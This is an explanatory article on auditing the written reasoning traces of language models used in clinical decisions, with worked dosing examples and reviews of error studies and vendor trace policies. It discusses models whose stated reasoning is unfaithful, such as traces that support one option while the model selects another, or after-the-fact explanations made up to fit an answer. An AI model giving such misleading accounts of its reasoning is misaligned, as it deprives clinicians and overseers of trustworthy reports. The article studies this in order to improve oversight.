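# Auditing the reasoning of language models during clinical work

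## What a reasoning audit checks and where it sits in clinical work

A reasoning audit uses stated criteria to check the text a language model writes on its way to an answer. In medicine, the answer may be a diagnosis, a drug dose or a decision to send a patient home, and the text is the model's account of how it reached that answer. Checking only the answer is not enough, because a model can reach the right answer for one patient through faulty reasoning that may fail for the next. Clinicians can read these accounts themselves, but this is slow, so much recent work uses software for part of the reading. The most demanding version does this while treatment is still under way.

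### Language models and reasoning traces

A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of writing until it predicts the next token well, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. In *Critique of impure reason*, a review in *eLife*, Sim and Chen (2025) call a model medical if it does the central work in a clinical task, even if it wasn't trained on medical text. This broad definition fits practice, since most of the systems they survey start from general-purpose models of the GPT or LLaMA families.

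A model can answer a hard question directly, or its user can prompt it to write out intermediate steps first, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Reasoning models write these steps without being prompted. Their developers train them to write at length before answering, often using worked examples and then rewards for good outputs. OpenAI's o1 series was an early example. The text a model writes before its answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A step is one segment of the trace, usually a sentence or a numbered item.

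A trace is output that the model generates by the same process as its answer, not a transcript of the computation. Writing a trace does not always improve the answer. Sim and Chen report that the developers of Med-R1, a model for questions about medical images, got higher accuracy from versions trained to answer without written steps.

In their review, Sim and Chen mainly complain that medicine has mostly measured the conclusions models reach and neglected the reasoning behind them. They separate the reasoning outcome, which is reaching a conclusion, from reasoning behaviour, which is the logic that leads there. They sort existing evaluations into four groups. Conclusion-based methods score the final answer, typically on licensing-exam questions. In rationale-based methods, clinicians grade the reasoning trace with a rubric, software compares it with a reference trace, or a second language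 model grades it. Mechanistic methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. In interactive evaluation, the examiner challenges the model's conclusion or releases the evidence in stages. Sim and Chen found plenty of conclusion-based scoring, few medical studies using the other methods, and no standard approach. The models they discuss (o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5) already look dated, but the complaint does not depend on them.

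### Where models enter care

*AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical*, a 2026 trade-press article in TechTarget, broadly defines clinical reasoning as the process by which clinicians combine medical knowledge with information about a patient to reach a diagnosis and a treatment plan. David Liebovitz, who co-directs an institute for AI in medicine at Northwestern, says in the article that methods for measuring clinical reasoning exist but that there is no agreed standard. Some methods measure whether the clinician weighed the right data, and others whether the questions asked reduced the uncertainty. Anyone who audits reasoning has to choose among such criteria and say which ones they chose.

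A model could give advice at each stage of an emergency department visit. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) follows these stages in a test set built from 25,174 de-identified notes on 3,437 patients at one academic medical center. When a patient arrives, staff assign an urgency score from 1 (critical) to 5 (non-urgent). Clinicians then review the record, assess the patient and choose treatment. Finally, they settle the diagnosis and the disposition, meaning whether the patient goes home, stays under observation, enters the hospital or transfers elsewhere. The study tested models at these stages using past records, so none of their output affected any patient's care.

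Documentation is the most established daily use of language models in clinical work. Mehandru and colleagues report that ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note, have shown clear value, but they find the evidence on decision-making mixed. They cite work in which o1 outperformed physician baselines on published cases, and randomized trials in which physicians with access to GPT-4 reasoned no better about diagnoses than physicians with conventional resources.

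What an audit can check depends on where the model is used in clinical work. An urgency score or a drug order rests on an argument, which can be wrong. A drafted note or discharge summary is mostly a set of claims about what happened, so the natural check is whether each sentence has a source. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) describes a tool that does this for summaries of consultations and radiology findings. It links each generated sentence to its source material and flags sentences with weak support. Its developers call this a clinical audit layer. The name is fair, but a summary may contain no reasoning, and tracing sentences to sources does not show that the tool can judge an inference.

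### Four questions about a trace

An auditor with a trace in hand can ask four separate things about it.

1. Truth: is each statement correct, as medicine, as arithmetic and as fact?
2. Grounding: does this patient's record, or a cited source, support the statement?
3. Procedure: does the trace go through the steps that the relevant guideline, drug label or scoring rule requires?
4. Faithfulness: did the stated reasons drive the model's answer?

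A trace can pass one check and fail another. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for spreading audits over many independent checkers, includes a constructed example that shows most of the ways this can happen. A 58-year-old man has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Doctors estimate that risk with the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which adds points for heart failure, hypertension, age (in two bands), diabetes, earlier stroke, vascular disease and female sex. He has hypertension and diabetes, so he scores 2, which in the example leads to a recommendation of an anticoagulant, a drug that reduces clotting.

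Two reasoning traces both reach a score of 2, so a check of the score alone passes both. In the first, the model works through all eight rules and takes each fact from the right place in the notes. In the second, it confuses the patient's age with his weight and his creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function), skips the rule for ages 65 to 74, and merges the rules on vascular disease and sex. It also infers hypertension from the raised creatinine, although the notes list hypertension explicitly.

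The step about hypertension passes on truth because the man does have hypertension. But the evidence it cites is a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, which does not establish high blood pressure, so an auditor who compares the step with that evidence should fail it on grounding. A statement can also match a note word for word but be false of the patient today, because charts hold old weights and lists of drugs that the patient stopped taking years ago.

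The missing age rule is a different sort of failure. The trace never mentions the rule, so a checker that works sentence by sentence has no false or unsupported statement to find. To catch the omission, the auditor needs a list of what the trace should contain, drawn up independently of it. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models across the sciences, reports that clinical experts already look for omitted diagnostic or therapeutic steps in traces, such as a check for conditions that rule out a treatment. The omission doesn't affect this man's score because he is 58, but at 70 his score would be missing a point.

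Judging whether a reasoning step is true or follows procedure is usually harder than scoring rules make it look, because much of medicine is judgement. To measure how much that judgement varies, Mehandru and colleagues had emergency physicians rate, on a five-point scale, how much each new finding should raise or lower the likelihood of each candidate diagnosis. Two physicians working independently gave exactly the same rating 52.6% of the time. In one case described in full, GPT-5.2 Thinking reached the correct diagnosis even though the physicians' consensus was that some of its intermediate reasoning was wrong. Because physicians often disagree about the exact rating, an auditor has good grounds to fail a step that moves the likelihood of a diagnosis in the wrong direction, but much weaker grounds to fail one that moves it a little too far.

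Unlike the other properties an audit checks, faithfulness cannot be determined by reading the trace. Huang and colleagues argue that the model behind the bad trace would fail on slightly different patients. If the man's creatinine were a normal 0.9 mg/dL, the supposed evidence of hypertension would be gone, and the score would presumably drop to 1. That prediction assumes that the model reaches its score through the reasoning it writes. But the model may have picked up the word "hypertension" from the note and then produced a muddled justification, in which case the score would stay the same. The same doubt applies to the tidy trace, since the model could have reached its total without using the eight correct rules it wrote.

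An auditor can check whether a finding affected a model's answer by changing that finding in the input and seeing whether the answer changes. This check can also be applied to an agent, a system that carries out a work-up in several actions. An agent's transcript shows those actions, but its explanation may leave out the findings that led to a particular decision. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) proposes an agent that writes no explanation and returns a probability for each option. Its developers can remove or replace a test result, rerun the work-up in a few seconds and see which result changed the decision.

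Occasionally a model's written reasoning visibly contradicts its answer. Sim and Chen describe a clinician-led analysis of the model DeepSeek R1 that found cases of "CoT mismatch", in which the reasoning supported one option and the model selected another. Every step of such a trace could be true, grounded and procedurally complete, and the clinician would still receive the wrong answer. These cases are hard to reconcile with the same review's claim that understanding a model's reasoning behaviour is functionally equivalent to explainable AI, the effort to show why a system produced its output. The claim would hold for traces if they were reliably faithful, but Sim and Chen concede that they are an imperfect proxy. A trace can also be plausible, meaning that its stated reasons persuade a reader, and still fail on all four questions.

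Faithfulness may not matter much when the auditor is checking an answer about one patient against one written rule. If the steps are true, grounded and complete, and the answer follows from them, the answer is right whatever produced it. Faithfulness becomes important when someone uses the trace to predict what the model will do with the next patient.

### Who audits, when, and whose reasoning

Software makes all the checks in an automated audit, while in a semi-automated audit it checks every case and a person reviews the ones it selects. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) divided the work in a related way in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*. They replayed 300 cases, most of them past hospital admissions, in stages, and had AI systems decide at each stage using the evidence available by then. A judge model (a language model that grades another model's output) rated every decision for clinical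 validity and potential harm. People with clinical backgrounds then rated a random sample of the decisions, with three raters per decision, and senior physicians resolved the largest disagreements.

The human ratings in this design are used to correct the judge model's overall rates, not to catch individual bad cases. A hospital that wanted to protect particular patients would need another way to choose which cases people review. It would still need human reviewers, because the judge model and the clinicians disagreed most about potential harm. The study also audits only decisions (tests, treatments, dispositions), not the reasoning traces. Even so, its central result is the best reason to look beyond the final answer. In the hospital group, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included an earlier decision with moderate or severe potential harm.

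The judge model in that study was given the patient's documented final diagnosis, which no bedside check can have. Chen and colleagues wrote rules into its instructions to limit hindsight, but having the diagnosis still helps to expose risks that the treating team missed. A check during care has to work from the record as it stands and return its result before someone acts. Engineers call a check synchronous if it must finish before the output appears on the screen, and asynchronous if it runs alongside or afterwards. Later review can take hours and can reveal patterns across hundreds of patients, but it comes too late for the patient in question. Relying on clinicians to catch errors themselves is not obviously safe either. Chen and colleagues cite a live deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation.

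Auditing a model's reasoning also differs from using a model to audit a clinician's. Hospitals have long compared their staff's work with agreed standards, and a language model can help by reading a doctor's note and flagging problems such as a missing test. The closest evidence from live care is about software of this kind, and it applies only partly to auditing model reasoning. The doctor who wrote a note can explain what it meant, but a model asked about its trace will generate more text that is open to the same doubt as the trace.

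*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record of events and decisions in a system's life, from training runs to approvals. An organization can use it to reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorized it. A hospital will want such a record, if only to know which version of a model produced which reasoning trace, but the record doesn't establish whether a given step in the trace is correct, which is what a reasoning audit checks.

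### The apixaban case

In an invented case, an 82-year-old woman with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation needs apixaban, an anticoagulant sold as Eliquis. She weighs 58 kg today, but an old note in her record gives 68 kg. Her serum creatinine is 1.1 mg/dL. She takes no other drug that affects the dose.

The dosing rule comes from the Eliquis label approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the label's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, revised in April 2025, most patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation take 5 mg twice daily. Patients who meet at least two of three criteria, based on age, body weight and creatinine, take 2.5 mg twice daily. These criteria apply only to this use of the drug; treatment of an existing clot follows a different schedule.

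The model takes the weight from the old note.

| | Patient today | Model's trace |
|---|---|---|
| Age 80 or over | 82: met | 82: met |
| Weight 60 kg or less | 58 kg: met | 68 kg: not met |
| Creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more | 1.1 mg/dL: not met | 1.1 mg/dL: not met |
| Criteria met | 2 | 1 |
| Dose | 2.5 mg twice daily | 5 mg twice daily |

The correct dose is 2.5 mg twice daily. The model recommends double that dose, and the FDA warns that the drug can cause serious, potentially fatal bleeding.

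## The reasoning errors an audit has to catch

In the apixaban case, one outdated number produces the wrong dose. A program could catch that error by comparing each number in the trace with the latest entry in the record, but it would miss most other kinds of error. Someone building an audit therefore needs a list of error classes before choosing checks. Published lists vary in length. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test set for programs that score individual reasoning steps, uses 14 types. Six broader classes are enough to plan an audit, because each needs a different kind of comparison.

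### Six classes of error

A model invents a fact when it states something about the patient that is not in the record. Suppose the apixaban trace keeps the old weight but also includes a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL that no laboratory measured. The patient would then appear to meet two of the label's three criteria, age and creatinine, and the model would recommend 2.5 mg twice daily, which happens to be the correct dose.

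Omitted findings are facts or tests that should have shaped the answer but never appear. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a 2026 study of software for African primary care, describes a response that left out a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the right lower abdomen. An ectopic pregnancy can cause such pain and can be fatal. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), which tests AI agents that search patient records, has a separate category for required results that an agent saw but left out of its report. A program can find that kind of omission by comparing the agent's search log with the report, but this comparison can't detect a test that should have been ordered and wasn't.

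The apixaban error belongs to the class of outdated or misread data, since 68 kg was once the patient's true weight. A model can also misread events, for instance by treating a drug order as proof that the patient took the drug. *ClinicalMC* (2026) describes a subtler version. It sorts 200 model errors by hand into five types, one of which is the failure to notice a small but important change in the patient's condition, such as a slight shift in a laboratory result. The model may copy every number correctly and still miss that today's value differs from yesterday's.

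In a faulty inference, the facts are right but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) gives an example in which DeepSeek R1 had to choose the next treatment for porphyria cutanea tarda, a disease that makes skin blister in sunlight. The model correctly identified the disease and both standard treatments, removing blood and giving low-dose hydroxychloroquine. It chose the drug, largely because the patient's iron stores were normal. But removing blood is the first-line treatment and can work even when iron stores are normal.

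Premature commitment means settling on one diagnosis before the evidence supports it. In another case from the same study, a newborn was vomiting bile, and DeepSeek R1 fixed on duodenal atresia, in which the upper bowel is closed at birth, although the late onset and a normal prenatal ultrasound pointed to a ring of pancreatic tissue squeezing the bowel.

The last class is skipped rules. DeepSeek R1 correctly identified acute limb ischaemia, a sudden loss of blood supply to a limb, but chose surgery to remove the clot without first giving an infusion of the anticoagulant heparin. This is also an omission, but it deserves its own class because the missing step is part of a standard sequence that an auditor can write down in advance.

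These examples illustrate the classes but are weak evidence of how common they are. Moëll and colleagues used 100 examination questions and analysed in detail only the seven that the model got wrong, so faulty reasoning behind the other 93 answers would not appear in their list.

### GPT-4 on oncology notes

The most detailed count of reasoning errors on real clinical notes comes from a study by the Mayo Clinic and partner institutions, *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes* (Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked GPT-4 to reason step by step about what the notes contained. Two annotators first read 150 responses about ten patients with breast or pancreatic cancer. They marked the point where each response first departed from valid clinical reasoning, and kept adding error types until 25 responses in a row produced no new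 one. They then applied the scheme to 600 responses, from 15 questions on each of 40 notes.

The scheme has three levels. At the top it separates comprehension errors, in which the model brings in irrelevant or invented material, from reasoning errors. Reasoning errors divide into false associations, where a step is wrong, and missing steps, where a necessary step is absent. The lowest level has nine types, some with names from the psychology of human error:

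- Anchoring bias is a wrong step that puts too much weight on one piece of information.
- Confirmation bias is a failure to check whether the information was appropriate for the answer.
- Premature closure is reaching an appropriate answer without enough evidence.
- Stark omission is ignoring information needed to find the answer.

The definitions of the four errors are more useful to an auditor than their names because the definitions describe what the text contains or lacks. The names suggest a state of mind, which nobody can observe in a trace. Three of the four errors (confirmation bias, premature closure and stark omission) count as missing steps.

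To validate the scheme, the researchers collected 822 more responses, this time about 24 patients with prostate cancer at four stages of the disease. They removed the physician's assessment and plan from the notes and added questions that required analysis or a treatment recommendation. The annotators agreed closely on both sets of responses, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of at least 0.85 at every level of the scheme.

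GPT-4 made an error in 23.1% of its responses. Reasoning errors accounted for 85.4% of these, so about 19.7% of responses contained one. In the breast and pancreatic set, the overall error rate was higher, at 27.4%, although those questions only asked the model to extract information from the note. Confirmation bias was the most common error there (25.2% of errors), followed by factual errors (21.9%) and distortions caused by how the chart was organized (20.2%). In the prostate set, confirmation bias was most frequent in analysis questions, at 31.6% of errors, while anchoring and premature closure were most frequent in recommendations. After adjustment for other factors, recommendations were no more error-prone than extraction, so an audit limited to treatment advice would miss extraction errors that occur about as often.

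In the same study, two blinded reviewers rated 487 recommendations from 1 (potentially harmful) to 5 (optimal) and compared them with the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centers. Recommendations with reasoning errors scored markedly lower and departed from the guidelines more often. Confirmation bias, anchoring bias and stark omission were most strongly associated with the lowest scores. Part of this association may come from the method, because the annotators who labelled the reasoning could see the recommendation it led to, and a poor recommendation may have made them look harder for a faulty step.

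Kenaston and colleagues then tried to automate the labelling with three judge models. They identify these as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in their results, but list different versions of two of them in their methods section. The judges labelled the breast and pancreatic responses, 120 of which human annotators had marked as faulty. They matched the human label on only 25% to 35% of the faulty responses, compared with 87% to 95% of the sound ones. When the researchers asked a separate yes-or-no question about each error type, Claude matched the human label on 44% of the faulty responses, and the other two matched it on 28% and 29%.

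The paper calls error detection adequate and classification unreliable. Some mismatches came from judges that detected an error but misclassified it, so detection was better than these percentages suggest. Even so, a program that passed every response without reading it would have agreed with the annotators about 80% of the time, and no judge beat that by more than three percentage points. In the semi-automated audit the paper proposes, judges like these would keep many faulty traces from reaching an expert.

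### Newer models

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its error rates can't be used to estimate those of current models. The closest newer evidence also comes from oncology. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock et al., 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases that a haematologist wrote for the study. The models had to request information one item at a time over three rounds. Seventeen models produced full reasoning traces, and the researchers found errors in 8.8% of 1,008 traces. The rate ranged from 1.7% for the best models to 26.7% for the worst.

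The earlier 23% and the newer 9% are not directly comparable, because the newer count leaves out missed key findings, incomplete work-ups and wrong diagnoses, which the study measured separately. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, did the labelling, and the researchers checked a random sample of 50 traces.

The kinds of error are easier to compare than the rates. The most common were premature closure, anchoring and "search satisficing" (ending the search after finding one plausible explanation). Invented findings were rare. All comprehension errors, including invented findings, made up only about 3% of GPT-4's errors in the breast and pancreatic notes. Early mistakes also tended to last. Of the first-round diagnoses that were not fully correct, 65.6% were still not fully correct in the third round, though "not fully correct" includes diagnoses that named the right disease but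 missed the subtype.

The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, which held the genetic results that guide treatment. Even so, 91% of their reasoning traces reached the threshold for high-quality reasoning on a rubric adapted from one for doctors' admission notes, while average accuracy across all 32 models was 56%. A rubric that grades the argument will give a high score to a model that argues well from too little evidence.

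### How often models fail to list the alternatives

Before settling on a diagnosis, clinicians draw up a differential, the list of conditions that could explain the findings. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested this step at Mass General Brigham in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They presented 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, to 21 models in stages, asking about the differential, tests, final diagnosis and management, along with some miscellaneous questions. The models usually got the final diagnosis right, but their failure rates on differential questions often exceeded 80%.

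That second figure depends heavily on the scoring. Each question asks for all the options that apply, and an answer fails unless it includes every correct option and no incorrect ones. Missing an emergency counts the same as missing a rare condition. If a model judges each of a question's ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the rest, it gets all ten right with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20, and fails about 80% of such questions.

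The study's other results give a milder picture. In its regression on accuracy, differential questions come out about 21 percentage points below final-diagnosis questions, which is a real gap but a much smaller one. The summary score, called PrIME-LLM, points the same way. It plots a model's accuracy in the five kinds of question on five axes, joins the points and divides the area of the resulting polygon by the area for a perfect model. For accuracies r₁ to r₅ in order around the plot, the score is

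(r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5.

A model with an accuracy of 0.20 on the differential and perfect accuracy elsewhere would score only 0.68. The 11 models optimized for reasoning averaged 0.76, so the accuracies used to calculate the score probably include partial credit.

Rao and colleagues present PrIME-LLM as a better way to separate models than overall accuracy, because its scores range from 0.64 to 0.78 while accuracy ranges only from 0.81 to 0.90. Most of the extra spread comes from the formula, which gives a model with the same accuracy r in all five domains a score of r². Squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81. The two measures also rank the models almost identically.

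The criterion for a failed differential is strict, so the 80% figure does not mean that models overlook a serious alternative in four out of five patients. By contrast, in the African primary care study, which used a graded scale, 83% of responses considered the alternatives well, 15% did so partially and 1.6% had major gaps. However, the cases were different, and the scale was generous because a response could score well by rightly agreeing with the clinician's own differential.

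Other choices in the staged-case study limit how well its results apply to current use. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, a single medical student scored each response, and the cases are public, so models may have seen them in training. The paper's explanation, that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", may be right, but the study scored selected options and not reasoning traces, so it cannot show where in the reasoning the alternatives dropped out. A narrower test of whether the trace covers the few diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss would be more useful for an audit.

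### Which errors matter most, and which ones show

The best evidence on harm concerns models' recommendations, not the reasoning behind them. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases built from real requests by primary care doctors for specialist advice. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The automated grader often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A more lenient grader would lower the share of severe errors that were omissions, but they would probably still be the most common kind.

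None of these studies ranks all six classes. The order below, from most to least likely harm, is a judgement based on the harm ratings and how often each kind of error appeared.

| Error class | Likely harm | Visibility in the trace | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted findings | Highest; omissions dominate severe errors | None, unless a log shows that the model saw the result | A separate list of what the case requires |
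| Premature commitment | High; hard to reverse later | Partial: few or no alternatives | The diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss |
| Skipped rules | High for doses and urgent treatment | None, but the rule exists in writing | The guideline or drug label |
| Outdated or misread data | Varies with the decision that uses the value | Good | The record, with dates |
| Faulty inference | Varies widely | Good, but hard to judge | Medical knowledge |
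| Invented facts | Can be severe, but rare in the oncology studies | Good | The record |

The more harmful errors tend to be harder to detect. The errors that software can find most easily, by comparing a sentence with the record, are mostly in the lower half of the table. An audit that only makes such comparisons could report a high pass rate and still miss most of the errors that could seriously hurt a patient.

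Omissions are hard for human readers to notice too. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one, and that people stop checking a system that is usually right because they come to trust it. Suppose the apixaban trace gave the patient's age as 82 and her creatinine as 1.1 mg/dL, correctly said that one of these two values met its criterion, and recommended 5 mg. Every statement before the recommendation would be true, and only a reader who already knew that the label has a third criterion would think to ask about her weight.

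## What can be extracted from the model: raw reasoning, summaries and internal activations

So far, the auditor of the apixaban case has been able to read the whole trace. But what a hospital can check depends on the model it chooses. A hospital that buys access to a leading commercial model usually can't read the raw trace, because the large providers withhold it and return a summary at most.

An audit might obtain five kinds of material from a model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. Internal activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing each token.

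| Material | Who can get it | What it leaves out | What an audit of it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Anyone running an open-weight model | Work the model does without writing it down | Whether the written steps are true, grounded and complete |
| Provider's summary | Customers who switch it on | Details, and sometimes everything | That some errors occurred, but not that none did |
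| Explanation on request | Any user | Possibly the reasoning behind the answer | Whether the answer can be justified |
| Log of tool calls and retrieved records | Whoever runs the tools | What the model did with the results | What the model looked up and received |
| Internal activations | Anyone holding the weights | Readable reasons | A statistical warning of error |

Traces, summaries and explanations are all text, and they show only what Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo call "expressed reasoning" in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). To learn about the process behind the answer, the auditor has to experiment on the model (covered in a later section) or look at its activations.

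### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return

A hospital's software usually reaches a commercial model through an API, an interface for sending requests and receiving results. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide to reasoning in its Claude models, no setting returns the raw trace. Customers can request a summary, but recent models omit it by default. The API does return the complete trace in encrypted form, so a hospital may have the full reasoning behind a dose on its own servers but be unable to read it. When the model uses tools, the hospital's software must send the encrypted trace back unchanged so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning.

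OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the GPT-5.5 generation, describes much the same arrangement, in which customers never see the raw reasoning tokens. They can request a summary, though they may have to verify their organization first. They also get a count of the reasoning tokens, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires software to omit requests for token probabilities when reasoning is on. These probabilities show how strongly the model favoured each token over the alternatives, and an auditor could have used them as a rough sign of uncertainty.

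Gemini models return only the final output unless the customer enables thought summaries, which Google's *Gemini thinking* describes as synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts. Their internal reasoning also comes back encrypted. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that OpenAI shows only summaries for safety reasons, and Anthropic says that its summaries prevent misuse.

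Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return summaries, according to the Amazon Web Services page *Differences in thinking across model versions*. A research group that graded Claude 3.7's raw traces could not do the same with the Claude 4 models.

Open-weight models are the exception because developers can read their raw reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers should pass on the raw trace of gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. It rules out passing on the raw trace of OpenAI's hosted models for now.

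Running a large open-weight model takes powerful hardware. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran most of their open-weight models on eight data-centre graphics processors, but used a cloud service for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. When it gave only answers, R1 averaged 44.2 points out of 100 on clinical text tasks, level with GPT-4o and just behind Gemini 2.5 Flash at 44.8, both of which are closed models. Newer models have overtaken all three, so a hospital choosing today would need a new comparison.

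### What a summary can support

Anthropic summarizes a model's reasoning with a different model, so an auditor who finds an error in a summary can't tell which of the two made it.

Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a clinical audit often depends on details. The raw apixaban trace might contain a line that gives the weight as 68 kg and names the old note. A fair summary could say that the model compared the patient with the label's criteria and found that only her age qualified. That summary would be accurate, but it would omit the recorded weight, so the auditor couldn't check it against the chart. A summary without errors is therefore only weak evidence that the trace had none, though any error that does appear is worth following up.

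A response may also come without a summary. Recent Claude models adjust how much they reason to the request, and may return no reasoning for one they treat as simple. Gemini can return a reasoning block with no summary for the same reason. Either could plausibly happen with a short, routine dosing question.

Summaries can also be missing because of faults. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply apparently from company staff describes missing o3 summaries as known and expected under certain conditions, particularly when the request includes tools. In another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a participant reproduced a fault in which three GPT-5 models returned empty summaries in one of the available settings. Forum posts can't show how often this happens, but audit software should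 still count an empty summary as an unchecked case, because software that only looks for errors will let it pass.

Several Claude models write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching. When the customer has switched summaries on, these updates arrive in the same form as summaries of reasoning, and according to Anthropic the customer can't tell them apart. An auditor may therefore mistake a progress update for a summary of reasoning and grade it.

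### Explanations on request, and tool logs

A hospital can also ask the model to justify its answer in the reply itself. This is the only available text whose contents the hospital can specify. It could require the model to list each dosing criterion, the value it used, and the date and source of that value. For the apixaban dose, an accurate list would show the 68 kg weight and its date, and software could compare both with the chart.

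Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the reply. Asking for the facts and rules that support a dose is a different request, but a hospital would have to test whether the models answer its own prompts.

A model asked to explain an answer may no longer have access to the reasoning behind it. OpenAI describes an arrangement for GPT-5.5 in which the visible text carries over from one turn of the conversation to the next, but the reasoning tokens don't. If a clinician then asks why the model chose 5 mg, the model has only the notes and its own earlier answer to work from. Recent Claude models keep earlier reasoning available if the hospital's software sends the encrypted blocks back, and OpenAI lists persisted reasoning among the features of GPT-6. The model can then use that reasoning when it explains its answer, but the explanation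 may still be unfaithful.

When a model works as an agent, its tool calls and their results provide another record. To search a patient's chart, the model issues a tool call, which is a structured request such as "body weight, last 12 months". The hospital's software runs the search and returns the result. Claude's tool calls stay readable when its reasoning is hidden. Google lists Gemini's function calls as separate steps, and under GPT-6 the customer's application still runs the tools it defines. The hospital can therefore log every request and result itself. Ordinary software writes this log, so doubts about whether a model's account of its reasoning is faithful don't apply to it.

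In the apixaban case, a reviewer could use the log to distinguish two failures that look identical in the answer. If the search returned only the old note, the fault lies in the search or the chart. If it returned both weights and the model used 68 kg, the model made the error. But the log can't show why the model used one weight rather than the other, and there is no log if the software pasted the whole chart into the prompt.

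### The cost of asking for written steps

Asking a model to write out its reasoning can make its answer worse. Wu and colleagues tested 95 models on 87 tasks built from health-record notes, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. The tasks included assigning diagnoses, extracting information and answering questions. The researchers told each model to return only the answer in one condition and to reason step by step first in the other.

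When they wrote out their steps, 82 of the 95 models (86.3%) had a lower average score. The best models lost little (1.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.1 for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.5 for GPT-4o), and weaker models tended to lose more. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than a point. The direction of the effect stayed the same when the researchers repeated the test on four models with differently worded instructions.

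They propose several causes, including that errors accumulate in long traces. When they sorted each model's answers by trace length, the loss relative to the answer-only score on the same items grew with length, from about 5% to about 15% for GPT-4o. This comparison controls for how hard each item is without written steps, but it doesn't show whether longer traces cause the errors, since a model may also write more when it has already gone wrong.

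Another proposed cause is that traces drift away from the patient. The researchers used a program to extract the medical concepts in each note and each trace, and calculated how much of the note the trace covered:

coverage = |C_r ∩ C_x| / |C_x|

Here C_x is the set of concepts in the note and C_r is the set in the trace. Higher coverage was associated with higher accuracy and a smaller drop in accuracy from writing out reasoning steps. Traces that led to wrong answers also contained more numbers, units and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count. This is a concern for dosing, which depends on numbers and units.

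On three tasks based on hospital records, the researchers also had OpenAI's o3 grade the traces of four models. It found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's traces and 25.4% of those from Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, but omissions in only 1.7% and 3.0%. A clinical expert checked a random subset of 200 and agreed with nearly all the errors o3 had flagged. That agreement doesn't show how many omissions o3 missed, so the low omission rates are not reassuring. The expert also found that some traces treated a patient's past conditions as current, a mistake similar to the one in the apixaban case.

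This study measured the effect of asking for steps in the reply, so it isn't evidence against reasoning in general. Some of the models also reason on their own before they reply, and the researchers ran the Qwen3 family with this built-in reasoning on and off. Asked for answers only, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 41.0 with built-in reasoning and about 39.3 without. The instruction to write steps lowered its score by about 6.5 points in either mode. Five other sizes of Qwen3 also scored higher with built-in reasoning on.

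Part of the loss may come from formatting, because the scoring scripts had to find the answer at the end of a longer text. For one analysis, the researchers kept only models that gave valid responses more than 90% of the time, which suggests that others often gave invalid ones. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and since stronger models lost less, current ones may lose even less.

The Qwen3 result is the most useful part of the study for someone building an audit. Reading a trace that the model writes anyway doesn't reduce accuracy, but users of closed models can't do that. If they ask the model to write out steps before answering, the answer may get worse. Asking afterwards doesn't affect the answer, but the model may make up an explanation to fit it.

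### Why raw traces may become less informative

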